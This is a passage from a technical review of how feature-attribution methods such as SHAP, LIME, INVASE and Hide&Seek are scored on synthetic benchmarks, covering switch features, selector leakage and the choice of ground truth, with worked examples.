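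Clustering the raw features did not separate the phenotypes. Zheng and colleagues suggest that noise in the features may be the reason, but the ten informative features also come from a single normal distribution, so removing the other 20 would not have produced distinct clusters. The 2024 preprint reports that a gradient boosting classifier separated positive from negative cases almost perfectly. Its area under the ROC curve was 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen positive case outranked a randomly chosen negative one 99% of the time. Clustering the classifier's attributions worked much better than clustering the raw features, and the phenotypes emerged one after another as Zheng and colleagues increased the number of clusters.

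They score the result with a "correct rate", the share of cases in a cluster that are accurately categorised by their true phenotype. The preprint defines this measure but gives no values. The 2026 journal article reports rates equal or close to 100% for all phenotypes.

A correct rate of 100% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the measure does not penalise a method for splitting a true group. Suppose two true groups of 50 cases are each cut into two clusters of 25. All four clusters are pure, so the correct rate is 100%. Of the 4,950 pairs of cases, 2,450 share a true group and 1,200 share a cluster, and those 1,200 share both. Chance alone would put 2,450 × 1,200 / 4,950 = 594 pairs together in both groupings. The adjusted Rand index (ARI), in an equivalent form that counts only the pairs placed together, is

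(1,200 − 594) / ( (2,450 + 1,200)/2 − 594 ) = 0.49

A correct rate near 100% does mean a near-perfect match if the method returns exactly one cluster per phenotype. An ARI or AMI would have settled the question. Lin and Fukuyama give no such score either, so the merged-class tests of 2019 are still better numerical evidence than these two newer simulations.

The cohort's rules also leave a gap. A draw can satisfy none of them, and the probability is easy to work out. When x₁₀ is above 0.5, a draw misses β with probability 0.691 and cannot match γ or δ. When x₁₀ is lower, it misses β with probability 1 − 0.309² = 0.905, and misses γ and δ with probability 1 − 0.309 × 0.691 = 0.787 each. The probability of matching no positive phenotype is therefore

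0.309 × 0.691 + 0.691 × 0.905 × 0.787² = 0.60

Multiplying by 0.875, the probability of missing α, gives 0.53, so more than half of random draws belong to no phenotype. Another 5% (0.125 × 0.40) match both the negative phenotype and a positive one.

Zheng and colleagues write that each sample is assigned to a phenotype, but they do not explain in their description of the cohort what they did with these draws. The choice affects how hard the test is. If they kept only cases that match exactly one rule, a case is negative exactly when x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all below zero. A classifier could then label every case correctly from those three features without learning anything about β, γ or δ. If they instead counted the unmatched draws as negative, the classifier had to learn the positive rules. Their classifier apparently did learn them, because the features with the largest attributions in each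 phenotype overlapped with the features in that phenotype's rule.

### From tests to use

The best-known application came before most of these tests. In *Supervised Clustering for Subgroup Discovery*, Cooper, Doyle and Bourke (2021) clustered the attributions for 2,479 people who had tested positive for COVID-19 and reported their symptoms. They found 16 patterns of symptoms that simple decision rules could tell apart. Zheng and colleagues credit them with the sequence that Lin and Fukuyama also follow, from XGBoost through SHAP and UMAP to HDBSCAN. There are no known subgroups to compare the 16 groups with, but other researchers can easily use the short rules to check them in new patients.

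Cohen, Huan and Ni (2023) applied the approach to industrial data in *Shapley-based Explainable AI for Clustering Applications in Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis*. One of their data sets has 59,077 heat maps from semiconductor manufacturing. Experts had labelled about 1,000 of them as showing one of two kinds of fault. Clustering without labels did not separate the faults into their own groups, but clustering attributions from a model trained on the partial labels gave clearly better clusters. In a second data set, on aircraft engine wear, rules with at most two conditions described 12 of 16 clusters with a precision above 0.85, meaning that more than 85% of the cases that satisfied a rule belonged to its cluster.

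The semiconductor result is evidence that attributions reveal differences a model has learned. It is weaker evidence that clustering them reveals hidden subgroups, because the experts' labels already distinguished the two kinds of fault. In the merged-class tests and the delirium cohort, by contrast, the classifier never received the distinction that the clustering later recovered.

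## The case for scoring each attribution against its subgroup's own coefficients

Clustering depends only on the distances between cases in attribution space, and shuffling the columns doesn't change those distances. Suppose a faulty program computed the attributions for Lin and Fukuyama's data correctly but swapped the columns for x₁ and x₂ with those for x₃ and x₄. The same four groups would appear, and any agreement score would be unchanged, even though the attributions would be assigned to the wrong features. Some researchers therefore prefer a stricter test, which checks for each case whether the method identifies the features that matter in that case's subgroup.

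This test needs a simulation whose subgroups depend on different features. Lin and Fukuyama's design does not qualify, because x₁ and x₂ dominate both pathways to Class 3. The usual solution is a switch feature, such as x₁₀ in the delirium cohort of Zheng and colleagues. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. Troponin is a blood marker of heart injury. In a patient with chest pain and abnormal troponin, heart imaging helps predict the risk of death. If troponin is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A good explanation should include troponin for both kinds of patient, and the relevant scan for each.

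### The switch in L2X

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, built a switch data set to test L2X, their method for choosing the most informative features of each case. The switch X₁ comes with equal probability from a normal distribution centred at 3 or from one centred at −3. If it comes from the one at 3, the probability of class 1 rises with

X₂² + X₃² + X₄² + X₅² − 4

and otherwise with

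−100 sin(2X₆) + 2|X₇| + X₈ + exp(−X₉)

Each case therefore has five important features, the switch and four others. (Chen and colleagues swap the two sets of features elsewhere in the paper, which doesn't change the test's difficulty.) If both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, the sign of X₁ identifies the right formula in 99.9% of cases.

Chen and colleagues trained a neural network on these data and used six methods, including SHAP and L2X, to rank the features of each case. They scored each method by the median rank of the five important features, which is 3 at best. L2X did best on the switch data. However, a method can get the best score without finding the switch. If it ranks the other four important features 1 to 4 and the switch last, the median is still 3.

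### Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6

Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, introduced a method that can choose a different number of features for each case. Later researchers have reused three of its test problems, Syn4 to Syn6. Each case has 11 independent features with standard normal distributions. The probability of class 1 is 1 / (1 + exp(U)), so a higher U makes class 1 less likely. Three formulas for U are available:

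A: U = X₁X₂

B: U = X₃² + X₄² + X₅² + X₆² − 4

C: U = −10 sin(0.2X₇) + |X₈| + X₉ + exp(−X₁₀) − 2.4

The switch X₁₁ determines which one applies.

| Problem | X₁₁ below 0 | X₁₁ at least 0 | Important features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn4 | A | B | X₁, X₂, X₁₁ or X₃ to X₆, X₁₁ |
| Syn5 | A | C | X₁, X₂, X₁₁ or X₇ to X₁₀, X₁₁ |
| Syn6 | B | C | X₃ to X₆, X₁₁ or X₇ to X₁₀, X₁₁ |

The constants 4 and 2.4 make the switch hard to find because they bring the formulas' averages close together. Formula A averages 0, and so does B, because each square averages 1 and the constant 4 offsets their sum. In formula C, |X₈| averages 0.80, exp(−X₁₀) averages 1.65, and the other two terms average 0, so subtracting 2.4 leaves an average of 0.05. Moving X₁₁ across zero therefore hardly changes the average of U. The switch matters because it changes which other features affect U.

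Formula C is the version in the INVASE code. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) points out that the INVASE paper prints 2X₇ inside the sine instead of 0.2X₇, along with other differences. This difference matters a good deal because with 2X₇ the feature's effect reverses direction at ±0.79, and 43% of cases lie beyond those points. With 0.2X₇ it reverses at ±7.9, and values that extreme practically never occur.

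Researchers use two scores for these problems. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of a case's important features that the method selects. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of the selected features that are not important. Suppose a method selects X₁, X₂ and X₃ for a Syn4 case with a negative X₁₁. It has found two of the three important features, so its TPR is 67%, and one of its three selections is wrong, so its FDR is 33%. Researchers then average both scores over all cases.

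### How a selector can pass on the answer

L2X and INVASE each train a selector network and a predictor network together. The selector receives the whole case and chooses some features. The predictor receives only the chosen values, with zeros in place of the rest, and predicts the label. In INVASE, Yoon and colleagues also use a third network to help train the selector. Training rewards accurate predictions from few features, so the selector should keep the informative ones.

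The weakness is that the predictor can also learn from which features are blank. Jethani and colleagues trained L2X to classify images of handwritten digits from a single pixel per image, and it was right 96% of the time. When they gave the same pixels to a model trained separately on random selections of pixels, it was right 11.4% of the time, little better than guessing among ten digits. The selector had classified each image itself and used the pixel's position as a code for the answer.

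A switch is also redundant in the same way. In Syn4, the selector can keep X₁ and X₂ when X₁₁ is negative, and X₃ to X₆ otherwise. The selection then shows which formula applies, so keeping X₁₁ as well would add a feature without improving the prediction. Jethani and colleagues prove that when every branch uses a distinct set of features and each extra feature carries a penalty, the best solution under joint training omits the switch. Across the three problems, INVASE selected the switch in 38 to 47% of cases and L2X in 24 to 62%.

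Their own method, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random selections, in which each feature has a 50% chance of being visible, so the predictor cannot learn the selector's code. REAL-X selected the switch in every case, but it also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE, with an FDR of 3 to 11% compared with 1 to 3%.

Ellinson and colleagues show that a selector can omit the switch, X₁₁, even when its branches share features. The selector hides X₁₁ only when its value is on one side of zero, and the predictor learns that a missing X₁₁ means the value is on that side. For these problems, this omits the switch in half of all cases without reducing accuracy.

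INVASE's published scores fit this strategy closely. If it identified every important feature but omitted the switch on the positive side of zero, it would find four of the five important features in half of the Syn4 cases, for an average TPR of 90%. If it omitted the switch on the negative side instead, it would find two of three in half of the cases, for an average of 83%. The same two averages are possible for Syn5, while Syn6 gives 90% either way. Ellinson and colleagues report TPRs of 90, 83 and 90% on the three problems. They also calculate that INVASE would have scored above 99% on all three if it had always identified the switch.

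Avoiding leakage is an independent reason to count the switch, X₁₁, as important. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, prove that a selection carries no hidden information only if its probability depends solely on the values of the features it includes. In Syn4, choosing only X₁ and X₂ whenever X₁₁ is negative breaks this rule, because the choice depends on a feature that the selection leaves out. Including X₁₁ whatever its sign satisfies the rule, so the full list of important features is also a selection without leakage. Oosterhuis and colleagues argue that REAL-X reduces leakage but doesn't guarantee its absence.

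LIME explains a case by fitting a linear model to the original model's outputs for similar cases. Neither LIME nor SHAP has a jointly trained selector, so they cannot pass on the answer in this way, but they can still miss the switch for other reasons.

### Results from 2026

Ellinson and colleagues compared these methods with their own, Hide&Seek, which also trains a selector and a predictor together. It gives each feature a mask, a weight between 0 and 1, and replaces the unselected proportion of the feature with a random draw from that feature's values, so that no zeros reveal to the predictor what was masked. The researchers trained on 10,000 cases and tested on another 10,000. They applied SHAP to an XGBoost model and LIME to a neural network. For each case, they took the top five features from SHAP, LIME and L2X, and every feature with a mask above 0.5 from the other three methods.

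The table gives the median TPR, then the median FDR, over 20 runs. The last row is a baseline calculated for this report. For every case, it selects the same five features, which are the switch and the four other features of one branch.

| Method | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 99 / 4 | 97 / 3 | 98 / 4 |
| REAL-X | 98 / 15 | 88 / 9 | 91 / 4 |
| INVASE | 90 / 4 | 83 / 1 | 90 / 9 |
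| SHAP | 72 / 38 | 74 / 38 | 72 / 28 |
| LIME | 54 / 51 | 50 / 54 | 51 / 49 |
| L2X | 44 / 65 | 53 / 57 | 53 / 47 |
| Same five features every time | 67 / 40 | 67 / 40 | 60 / 40 |

For Syn4, the baseline is a fixed list of X₃ to X₆ and X₁₁. These are exactly the important features when X₁₁ is positive. When X₁₁ is negative, the list includes only one of the three important features, and four of its five entries are wrong. On average, it includes 67% of the important features, and 40% of its entries are wrong. SHAP does only slightly better on Syn4 and Syn5, and LIME does worse on all three problems. By this standard, SHAP adds little to a fixed list, even though it produces a separate explanation for every case.

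Requiring SHAP to select five features accounts for some of its errors. When only three features matter, at least two of the five selected must be wrong, which adds 20 percentage points to the average FDR on Syn4 and Syn5. But SHAP's FDR was 34% on Syn4 and 32% on Syn5 even when it had to select only three.

Ellinson and colleagues also measured how often each method selected the switch, X₁₁. It is important in every case, so a perfect method would score 1, while choosing five of the 11 features at random would score 5/11, or 0.45. The next table shows how this switch accuracy changes as the correlation between every pair of features rises. Each number is the average of one run each on Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6.

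| Method | No correlation | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| REAL-X | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.993 |
| SHAP | 0.813 | 0.815 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.967 |
| L2X | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.571 | 0.554 | 0.555 |
| INVASE | 0.547 | 0.561 | 0.788 | 0.688 | 0.844 |
| LIME | 0.179 | 0.285 | 0.339 | 0.675 | 0.875 |

LIME's score of 0.179 without correlation is well below chance. This is probably because the switch has almost no average effect on U, so a linear model gives it a small weight. INVASE's scores are too erratic to show a clear trend, rising from 0.059 at a correlation of 0.1 to 0.720 at 0.2.

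SHAP and LIME select the switch, X₁₁, more often as correlation rises, but this does not necessarily mean they detect switches better. Correlation also makes X₁₁ informative about the other features. In Syn4, for example, X₁X₂ averages 0.9 when the correlation is 0.9, while formula B still averages 0, so the sign of X₁₁ alone helps to predict U. A model may use the sign this way, and an attribution method may then select X₁₁ as an ordinary predictor.

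A method can also have high switch accuracy and still make many false discoveries. Ellinson and colleagues applied the same formulas to the real, highly correlated features of credit-card holders, with age as the switch. Hide&Seek's false discovery rate rose from 3 or 4% to between 28 and 39%.

### Why exact Shapley values lose points

When Ellinson and colleagues trained XGBoost on a million cases, SHAP's TPR rose from 64% to 98% on a simpler problem in which formula A applies to every case, but changed by at most four points on the three switch problems. This suggests that SHAP's low scores on the switch problems were not caused by XGBoost failing to learn the formulas.

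A small example, worked out here, shows that SHAP would not score perfectly even with a perfect model. In this example, the output is x₁ when a switch s is negative and x₂ when s is positive. All three features are independent, x₁ and x₂ average 0, and s is negative half the time. When s is negative, x₂ has no effect on the output.

If x₂ is revealed before s, the positive branch is still possible, and x₂ changes the average output by x₂/2. If x₂ is revealed after s, it changes nothing, so its attribution is x₂/4 on average. Revealing x₁ changes the average output by x₁/2 before s is revealed and by x₁ afterward, so its attribution is 3x₁/4. The attributions must add up to x₁, which leaves (x₁ − x₂)/4 for the switch s.

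| x₁ | x₂ | Output | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Attribution of s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | −0.75 |

In the first case, the switch gets zero attribution because both branches would give the same output. In the second, the largest attribution goes to a feature that the model ignores for this case. Both results are calculated correctly. The Shapley value compares a case with the whole population, and the model uses x₂ for half of that population.

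We can work out how often this costs SHAP points. Suppose x₁ and x₂ have standard normal distributions and the method names the two features with the largest attributions, ignoring sign. It is fully right when x₂ has the smallest of the three. Writing r for x₂/x₁, this requires |r| < 3 and |r| < |1 − r|, which together mean that r lies between −3 and 0.5. The ratio of two independent standard normal variables falls in that range with probability

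(arctan 0.5 + arctan 3) / π = 0.545

In the remaining 45.5% of cases, the method identifies only one of the two important features. The average TPR is therefore 0.545 + 0.455/2 = 77%. Choosing two of the three features at random would give an average of 67%.

SHAP may therefore have described the model correctly even when the TPR is in the seventies. But a TPR in that range does show that, when the data contain a switch, a reader who treats the features with the largest SHAP values as the ones that decide a case will often be wrong.

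Comparing attributions with the coefficients creates a similar problem. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for feature-attribution methods, did this with logistic regression models. It measured how closely each method's top features matched those with the largest coefficients, averaging over top-feature lists of every length. On a data set of home-equity credit applications, the gradient (the slope of the output with respect to each feature) scored 1.000, LIME 0.910, SHAP 0.195 and random attributions 0.149.

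The gradient was guaranteed a perfect score, because a logistic model's gradient is proportional to its coefficients for every case. SHAP values, as in the earlier example of schooling and savings, also scale with the feature's distance from a reference value, so an applicant whose income is at that value gets no attribution for it. A method that multiplies the gradient by the feature's value scored 0.205, almost the same as SHAP, so the multiplication explains most of the gap between SHAP and the gradient. A fairer test would compare SHAP values with the true coefficients multiplied by the same distances.

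### A mask and a set of weights for each cluster

Agarwal and colleagues also built a generator, SynthGauss, that gives each subgroup its own coefficients. With the default settings it works as follows.

1. Place ten cluster centres in a space of 20 features, each at a distance of 6 from the origin along its own axis. The first centre is at 6 on feature 1 and 0 on all others, the second at 6 on feature 2, and so on. Any two centres are 6√2, or about 8.5, apart.
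2. Draw the cases of each cluster from a normal distribution around its centre. Within a cluster, the features are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.
3. Give each cluster a random mask, a list of 20 zeros and ones. Each entry is 1 with probability 0.25, so on average five features matter in a cluster.
4. Give each cluster 20 random weights between −1 and 1, and multiply them by the mask.
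5. Compute each label from the case's features and its cluster's masked weights, using a function such as the one that converts log-odds into a probability.

The mask serves as the true explanation for every case in the cluster. Agarwal and colleagues designed the generator to answer the objection that a trained model may ignore the features in the formula. They prove that if the features are independent, the clusters are well separated and each cluster has a single true explanation, the most accurate model will follow that explanation in every cluster. The proof is by contradiction. If the most accurate model relied on other features in some cluster, one could build a more accurate model that relied on the right ones.

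### Does the theorem hold?

SynthGauss does not meet the theorem's first condition, that features be independent across the whole data set, because its features are independent only within each cluster. With clusters of equal size, feature 2 is above 3 in about 10% of all cases, nearly all of them from the second cluster. Among cases where feature 1 is above 3, feature 2 is above 3 only 0.3% of the time, because almost all of those cases are from the first cluster. Features 1 to 10 all depend on one another in this way.

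This dependence also exposes a gap in the proof. Suppose the masks of clusters 1 and 2 both keep only feature 11, with a weight of 0.8 in cluster 1 and −0.8 in cluster 2. A high value of feature 11 then favours opposite labels in the two clusters. A model that uses only feature 11 cannot distinguish the clusters, so it does no better than chance on them. A more accurate model has to identify each case's cluster from features 1 and 2, which both masks exclude, and apply that cluster's weight.

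Such conflicts are common under the default settings. Each cluster's mask has a 0.75 probability of excluding the feature that locates the cluster, so we should expect a conflict in seven or eight of the ten clusters. A model could identify the first cluster without feature 1 by eliminating the other nine, but it would then have to use features 2 to 10.

A defender of the theorem can reply that these features only locate the cluster, and that small changes in them do not affect the label. The numbers support this. For clusters of equal size, the odds that a case belongs to cluster 1 instead of cluster 2 are

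exp( 6(x₁ − x₂) )

At the centre of cluster 1, the odds are exp(36) to 1. Lowering x₁ from 6 to 5 reduces them to exp(30) to 1, which is still about ten trillion to one. An ideal model would keep applying the same rule, so its gradient with respect to x₁ would be practically zero unless the mask includes that feature. Only about one case in 10,000 lies on the wrong side of a boundary between clusters. If "using a feature" means having a non-zero local gradient, an ideal model follows the masks. However, the proof does not define "using a feature", and a model trained on a finite sample may have different gradients.

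Shapley values can disagree with the masks even for the ideal model. In an example with the two clusters above, the location of a case is a single feature and the output is the log-odds. A case in cluster 1 with x₁₁ = 1 has an output of 0.8. Unknown values in this example come from a pooled background of cases from both clusters.

| Known features | Average output, pooled background | Average output, cluster 1 only |
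|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Location | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 11 | (0.8 − 0.8)/2 = 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With the pooled background, neither feature alone changes the output, so each receives half the credit, 0.4. For the same model and case, if the unknown values come only from cluster 1, feature 11 receives the full 0.8 and location receives nothing, as the mask requires.

Location in SynthGauss is a switch, since it determines which weights apply, but a researcher who scored the pooled result against the SynthGauss masks would count the credit for location as an error. Syn4 always lists its switch as an important feature, so there the error would be giving the switch no credit. A score on either benchmark is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether that benchmark counts switches as important. Shapley values would agree with the SynthGauss masks if the background came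 from the same cluster as the point being explained, but a researcher can choose such a background only when the clusters are already known.

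## The case for taking the truth from the model

The masks in SynthGauss, the feature lists in Syn4 and the coefficients of a logistic formula all describe how a researcher generated the labels. A feature-attribution method explains a trained model and has no access to the labelling rule. If the model computes its predictions differently, a correct attribution will disagree with the rule, and a benchmark based on the rule will count the disagreement as an error.

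Faber and colleagues (2021) raised this objection in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, writing about graph neural networks, which make predictions about networks such as molecules. Researchers had tested explanations of these models by planting a small pattern, such as a house made of a square and a triangle, in a random graph. An explanation scored well if it pointed to the house. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises why Faber and colleagues distrusted such scores. A model may need only part of the pattern. It may also detect only one class's pattern and predict the other class by default, without using that class's pattern at all. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that the square or the triangle alone leads to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, so a model doesn't need to detect the whole house.

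### A correct explanation that scores zero

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the objection with four features. The labels depend only on A and B, but C is correlated with A, and D with B. A model can then rely on C and D and still be very accurate.

An example calculated for this report shows how accurate a model can be when it relies partly or wholly on features that don't determine the label. Let A and B be independent with standard normal distributions, and let the label be 1 when A + B is positive. Let C and D also be independent with standard normal distributions, where C has correlation r with A and D has correlation r with B. A model that predicts 1 when C + D is positive is wrong whenever the two sums have opposite signs, which happens with probability arccos(r)/π. A model that predicts 1 when the sum of all four features is positive has exactly half that error rate.

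| Correlation r | Accuracy using C and D only | Accuracy using all four equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 85.6% | 92.8% |
| 0.99 | 95.5% | 97.7% |
| 0.999 | 98.6% | 99.3% |

The model that uses only C and D gives a score of 1.6 to a case with A = 1, B = 0.5, C = 0.9 and D = 0.7. If unknown values come from randomly chosen cases, the Shapley values are 0.9 for C, 0.7 for D and zero for A and B. These values describe the model perfectly, but a benchmark that lists A and B as the important features would give them a true positive rate of 0% and a false discovery rate of 100%. A broken method that named A and B for every case, whatever the model, would get a perfect score.

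### Why equally accurate models can use different features

In this example, a model that used A and B would be slightly more accurate, but often there is no difference. If C is an exact copy of A, the models A, C and 3A − 2C give the same output for every case. When A and C both equal 2, the attributions of A and C are 2 and 0 under the first model, 0 and 2 under the second, and 6 and −4 under the third. All three fit the data equally well, so which one is learned depends on details of the training procedure. For example, a penalty on large coefficients makes a model rely more on a weight recorded in grams than on the same weight in kilograms, because the larger numbers need a smaller coefficient.

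Features can substitute for one another even if the researcher draws them independently. If Zheng and colleagues kept only the cases that match exactly one rule, x₁, x₂ and x₃ are enough to label their delirium cohort perfectly, as noted earlier. The three positive rules, which use only x₁₀ to x₁₆, are also enough, so two perfect classifiers could have no feature in common. Clustering the attributions of the classifier that uses x₁, x₂ and x₃ could separate the positive cases by which of those features are at least zero, but these groups would be unrelated to the three delirium phenotypes.

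Attributions that explain the class scores are not unique in Lin and Fukuyama's design, even though no feature can replace x₁ or x₂. Adding the same amount to all three scores does not change the softmax probabilities, even if that amount depends on the features. Subtracting 4x₁x₂ from every score removes the product term from Classes 1 and 2 and gives Class 3 a score of −4x₁x₂. The next table, also calculated for this report with the weak terms set to zero, compares the two versions at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = −3.

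| Attribution of x₁ | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published formula | −6 | −30 | 0 |
| Product term moved to Class 3 | 12 | −12 | 18 |
| Either version, minus its average over the classes | 6 | −18 | 12 |

Both versions predict the same probabilities for every case. A researcher who scored raw attributions against the published formula would mark the second version wrong. Subtracting each feature's average over the three classes removes the discrepancy.

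### Building the model by hand

One way to avoid the problem is to write the model directly instead of training it. Guidotti (2020), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, generated transparent classifiers whose reasons for each decision are known by design. Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Go Linear*, used the same generator with 4 to 64 features, at most 16 of them informative. For each of five feature counts, they made five rule-based and five linear classifiers, and they explained 2,048 cases per classifier.

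Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, built neural networks by hand and paired them with matching data. They borrowed the idea of a unit test from software engineering, where a short test checks a single behaviour. Their seven kinds of tabular test are:

- **Weighted sum:** the output is a sum of features multiplied by fixed weights.
- **Conflict:** one feature cancels the effect of another. For example, a normal temperature is less reassuring if the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever.
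- **Interaction:** a categorical feature decides the weight of a continuous one, so it acts as a switch.
- **Pertinent negative:** a value of zero carries information, as with a heart rate of zero.
- **Shattered gradient:** tiny changes in the input hardly alter the output but change its slope abruptly.
- **Uncertainty:** some features add the same amount to every class score and so have no effect on the probabilities.
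- **Boolean formula:** the output follows a logical rule made of AND, OR and NOT.

In most tests, Lee and colleagues derived the true attributions by setting features to a baseline value, usually zero. They measured each method's mean squared error against these attributions, on the hand-built network and on an ordinary network trained on the same data. The table gives the error, averaged over five runs, for the hand-built network first and then the trained one. Integrated gradients add up the model's slope along a straight line from a baseline to the case. KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling both estimate Shapley values.

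| Method | Weighted sum | Conflict | Interaction | Boolean OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.000 / 0.006 | 0.175 / 0.108 | 0.000 / 0.124 | 3.287 / 0.066 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.000 / 0.034 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 / 0.002 | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.352 / 0.180 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.010 / 0.034 |
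| LIME (linear) | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.179 / 0.253 | 0.099 / 0.104 | 0.064 / 0.063 |

Every method in the table passes the weighted-sum test. On the conflict test, the gradient methods do worse with the hand-built network than with the trained one. Lee and colleagues explain that the cancellation pushes the slope inside the hand-built network to zero, so neither feature receives credit. They suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over several neurons.

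The two Shapley methods differ by a factor of more than eight on the same hand-built conflict model. With the same model and baseline, both programs are estimating the same exact Shapley values, so the gap must come from how well each one estimates them. A poor benchmark result for "SHAP" may therefore reflect the software's settings.

A hand-built model can also expose programming errors. DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a reference input back through a network, had an average error of 62.9 on the hand-built uncertainty model, when the error should have been almost zero. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a widely used software library, which applied a normalisation step to the probabilities instead of the class scores. Applying it to the scores reduced the error to 0.000. On the trained network, the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, so testing trained models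 alone would not have revealed the fault.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that results on hand-built networks may not carry over to trained ones. Knowing how a model works also doesn't determine how to divide credit among its features. The zero errors on the interaction test imply that its reference gives the continuous feature its full weighted value and the switch nothing. Suppose the weight is 1 when the switch is 0 and 3 when it is 1, and that the switch is 1 and the continuous feature is 2. The output is 6, and the reference credits all of it to the continuous feature. With a baseline of zero, revealing the continuous feature first adds 2, and the switch then adds 4. In the other order, the switch adds 0 and the continuous feature adds 6. Averaging the two orders gives the exact Shapley values, 4 for the continuous feature and 2 for the switch, which the benchmark counts as an error.

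### Intervening on a trained model

Another approach keeps the trained model and measures what it responds to. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) change one feature at a time and take the resulting change in the model's output as the truth. This reference does not use the data-generating function, so it remains valid even if the model has learned the wrong features or predicts poorly.

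Their tabular test has three features, each between 0 and 1 in 100 steps of 0.01. The label is 1 when

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

The neural network was trained on about 4 million samples from a grid of 101³ = 1,030,301 distinct cases, so the samples cover each case about four times on average. The true importance of a feature is the fall in the network's output when that feature drops by one step. The lower value is also on the grid, so calculating this fall never requires an input unlike the training data.

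Miró-Nicolau and colleagues score a method by comparing each feature's share of the method's total attribution with its share in the reference. They take the smaller of the two shares for each feature and add these up, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Method | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.980 |
| LORE | 0.784 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.601 |
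| LIME | 0.560 |

To explain a case, LORE fits a small decision tree to the model's outputs for similar cases and extracts rules from the tree. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues convert LORE's output into attributions.

The gradient's near-perfect score follows almost directly from the definition. For a step as small as 0.01,

f(x) − f(x with xⱼ lowered by 0.01) ≈ 0.01 × (slope of f with respect to xⱼ)

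The factor 0.01 is the same for every feature, so it cancels when the attributions are converted to shares. The test therefore compares the gradient with a close approximation of itself. The other methods in the table, except LORE, use zero as their baseline or replacement value, so they estimate the effect of a much larger change.

These two kinds of change can give opposite rankings. The next table, calculated for this report, applies both to the weighted sum of sines in the labelling rule, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.5 and x₃ = 0.5. The sum is 0.765, of which x₁ contributes 0.5. But x₁ is at the peak of its sine curve, where the curve is flat, so reducing x₁ slightly leaves the sum almost unchanged.

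| Attribution | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Similarity to the one-step reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step reference | 1.4% | 65.7% | 32.9% | 1 |
| Gradient | 0% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0.99 |
| Shapley values, baseline of zero | 65.3% | 23.1% | 11.6% | 0.36 |

If the reference were instead how much the sum falls when a feature is set to zero, the Shapley values would score 1 and the gradient 0.35. The one-step reference shows which feature to adjust to change the output slightly, while the Shapley values show which feature accounts for the output being well above its value at zero. Both describe the same function correctly, so the ranking of methods depends on which description the researcher treats as the truth.

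Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' image test fits this explanation. Its intervention removes a whole body part from a bird's silhouette, and the gradient's similarity falls to 0.378, almost the same as the 0.380 for integrated gradients. Images differ from tables in other ways too, so the size of the intervention may not be the only cause.

Changing one feature at a time can also miss features that the model uses. Faber and colleagues give the example of a class that requires pattern A or pattern B. If a graph contains both, removing either one leaves the prediction unchanged, so neither appears to matter. Similarly, a patient with both of the gene variants discussed earlier remains ill if either one is removed, so each variant scores zero on this test, although its Shapley value is 0.125.

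### When the definition resembles the method

Katakam makes a related choice in the benchmark for AGOP-IxG, a new attribution method. AGOP-IxG multiplies the model's gradient by a matrix that strengthens the directions in which gradients are large across the training data, and then by the feature's distance from its average. In the two nonlinear tests, the true attribution is also a gradient multiplied by the feature's value, but Katakam takes that gradient from the data's score formula instead of the model.

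This definition can rank features differently from Shapley values. One of the benchmark's scores is x₀x₁ + x₂. For x₀ = 1, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1.5, gradient × input gives 2, 2 and 1.5, because it credits the whole product to both x₀ and x₁. Shapley values split the product equally between them, giving 1, 1 and 1.5. The benchmark therefore ranks x₂ last, while exact Shapley values rank it first, so SHAP would lose points here even if it explained the formula itself perfectly.

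However, the definition did not guarantee a win for every similar method. The next table shows each method's average rank correlation with the truth, which is 1 when the method puts the features in the right order.

| Method | Sparse nonlinear test | Interaction test |
|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| SHAP | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| Gradient × input | 0.400 | 0.431 |

Plain gradient × input applies the same calculation as the truth, but to the trained network instead of the formula, and it does worse than SHAP on both tests. Because the networks had fitted the label noise, their gradients probably differed a good deal from the formula's. AGOP-IxG may do better because its matrix suppresses some of this noise. If so, it is closer to the data truth partly because it departs from what the network computes at that point, and a test based on model truth might score it lower for that.

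### Models close to the best possible accuracy
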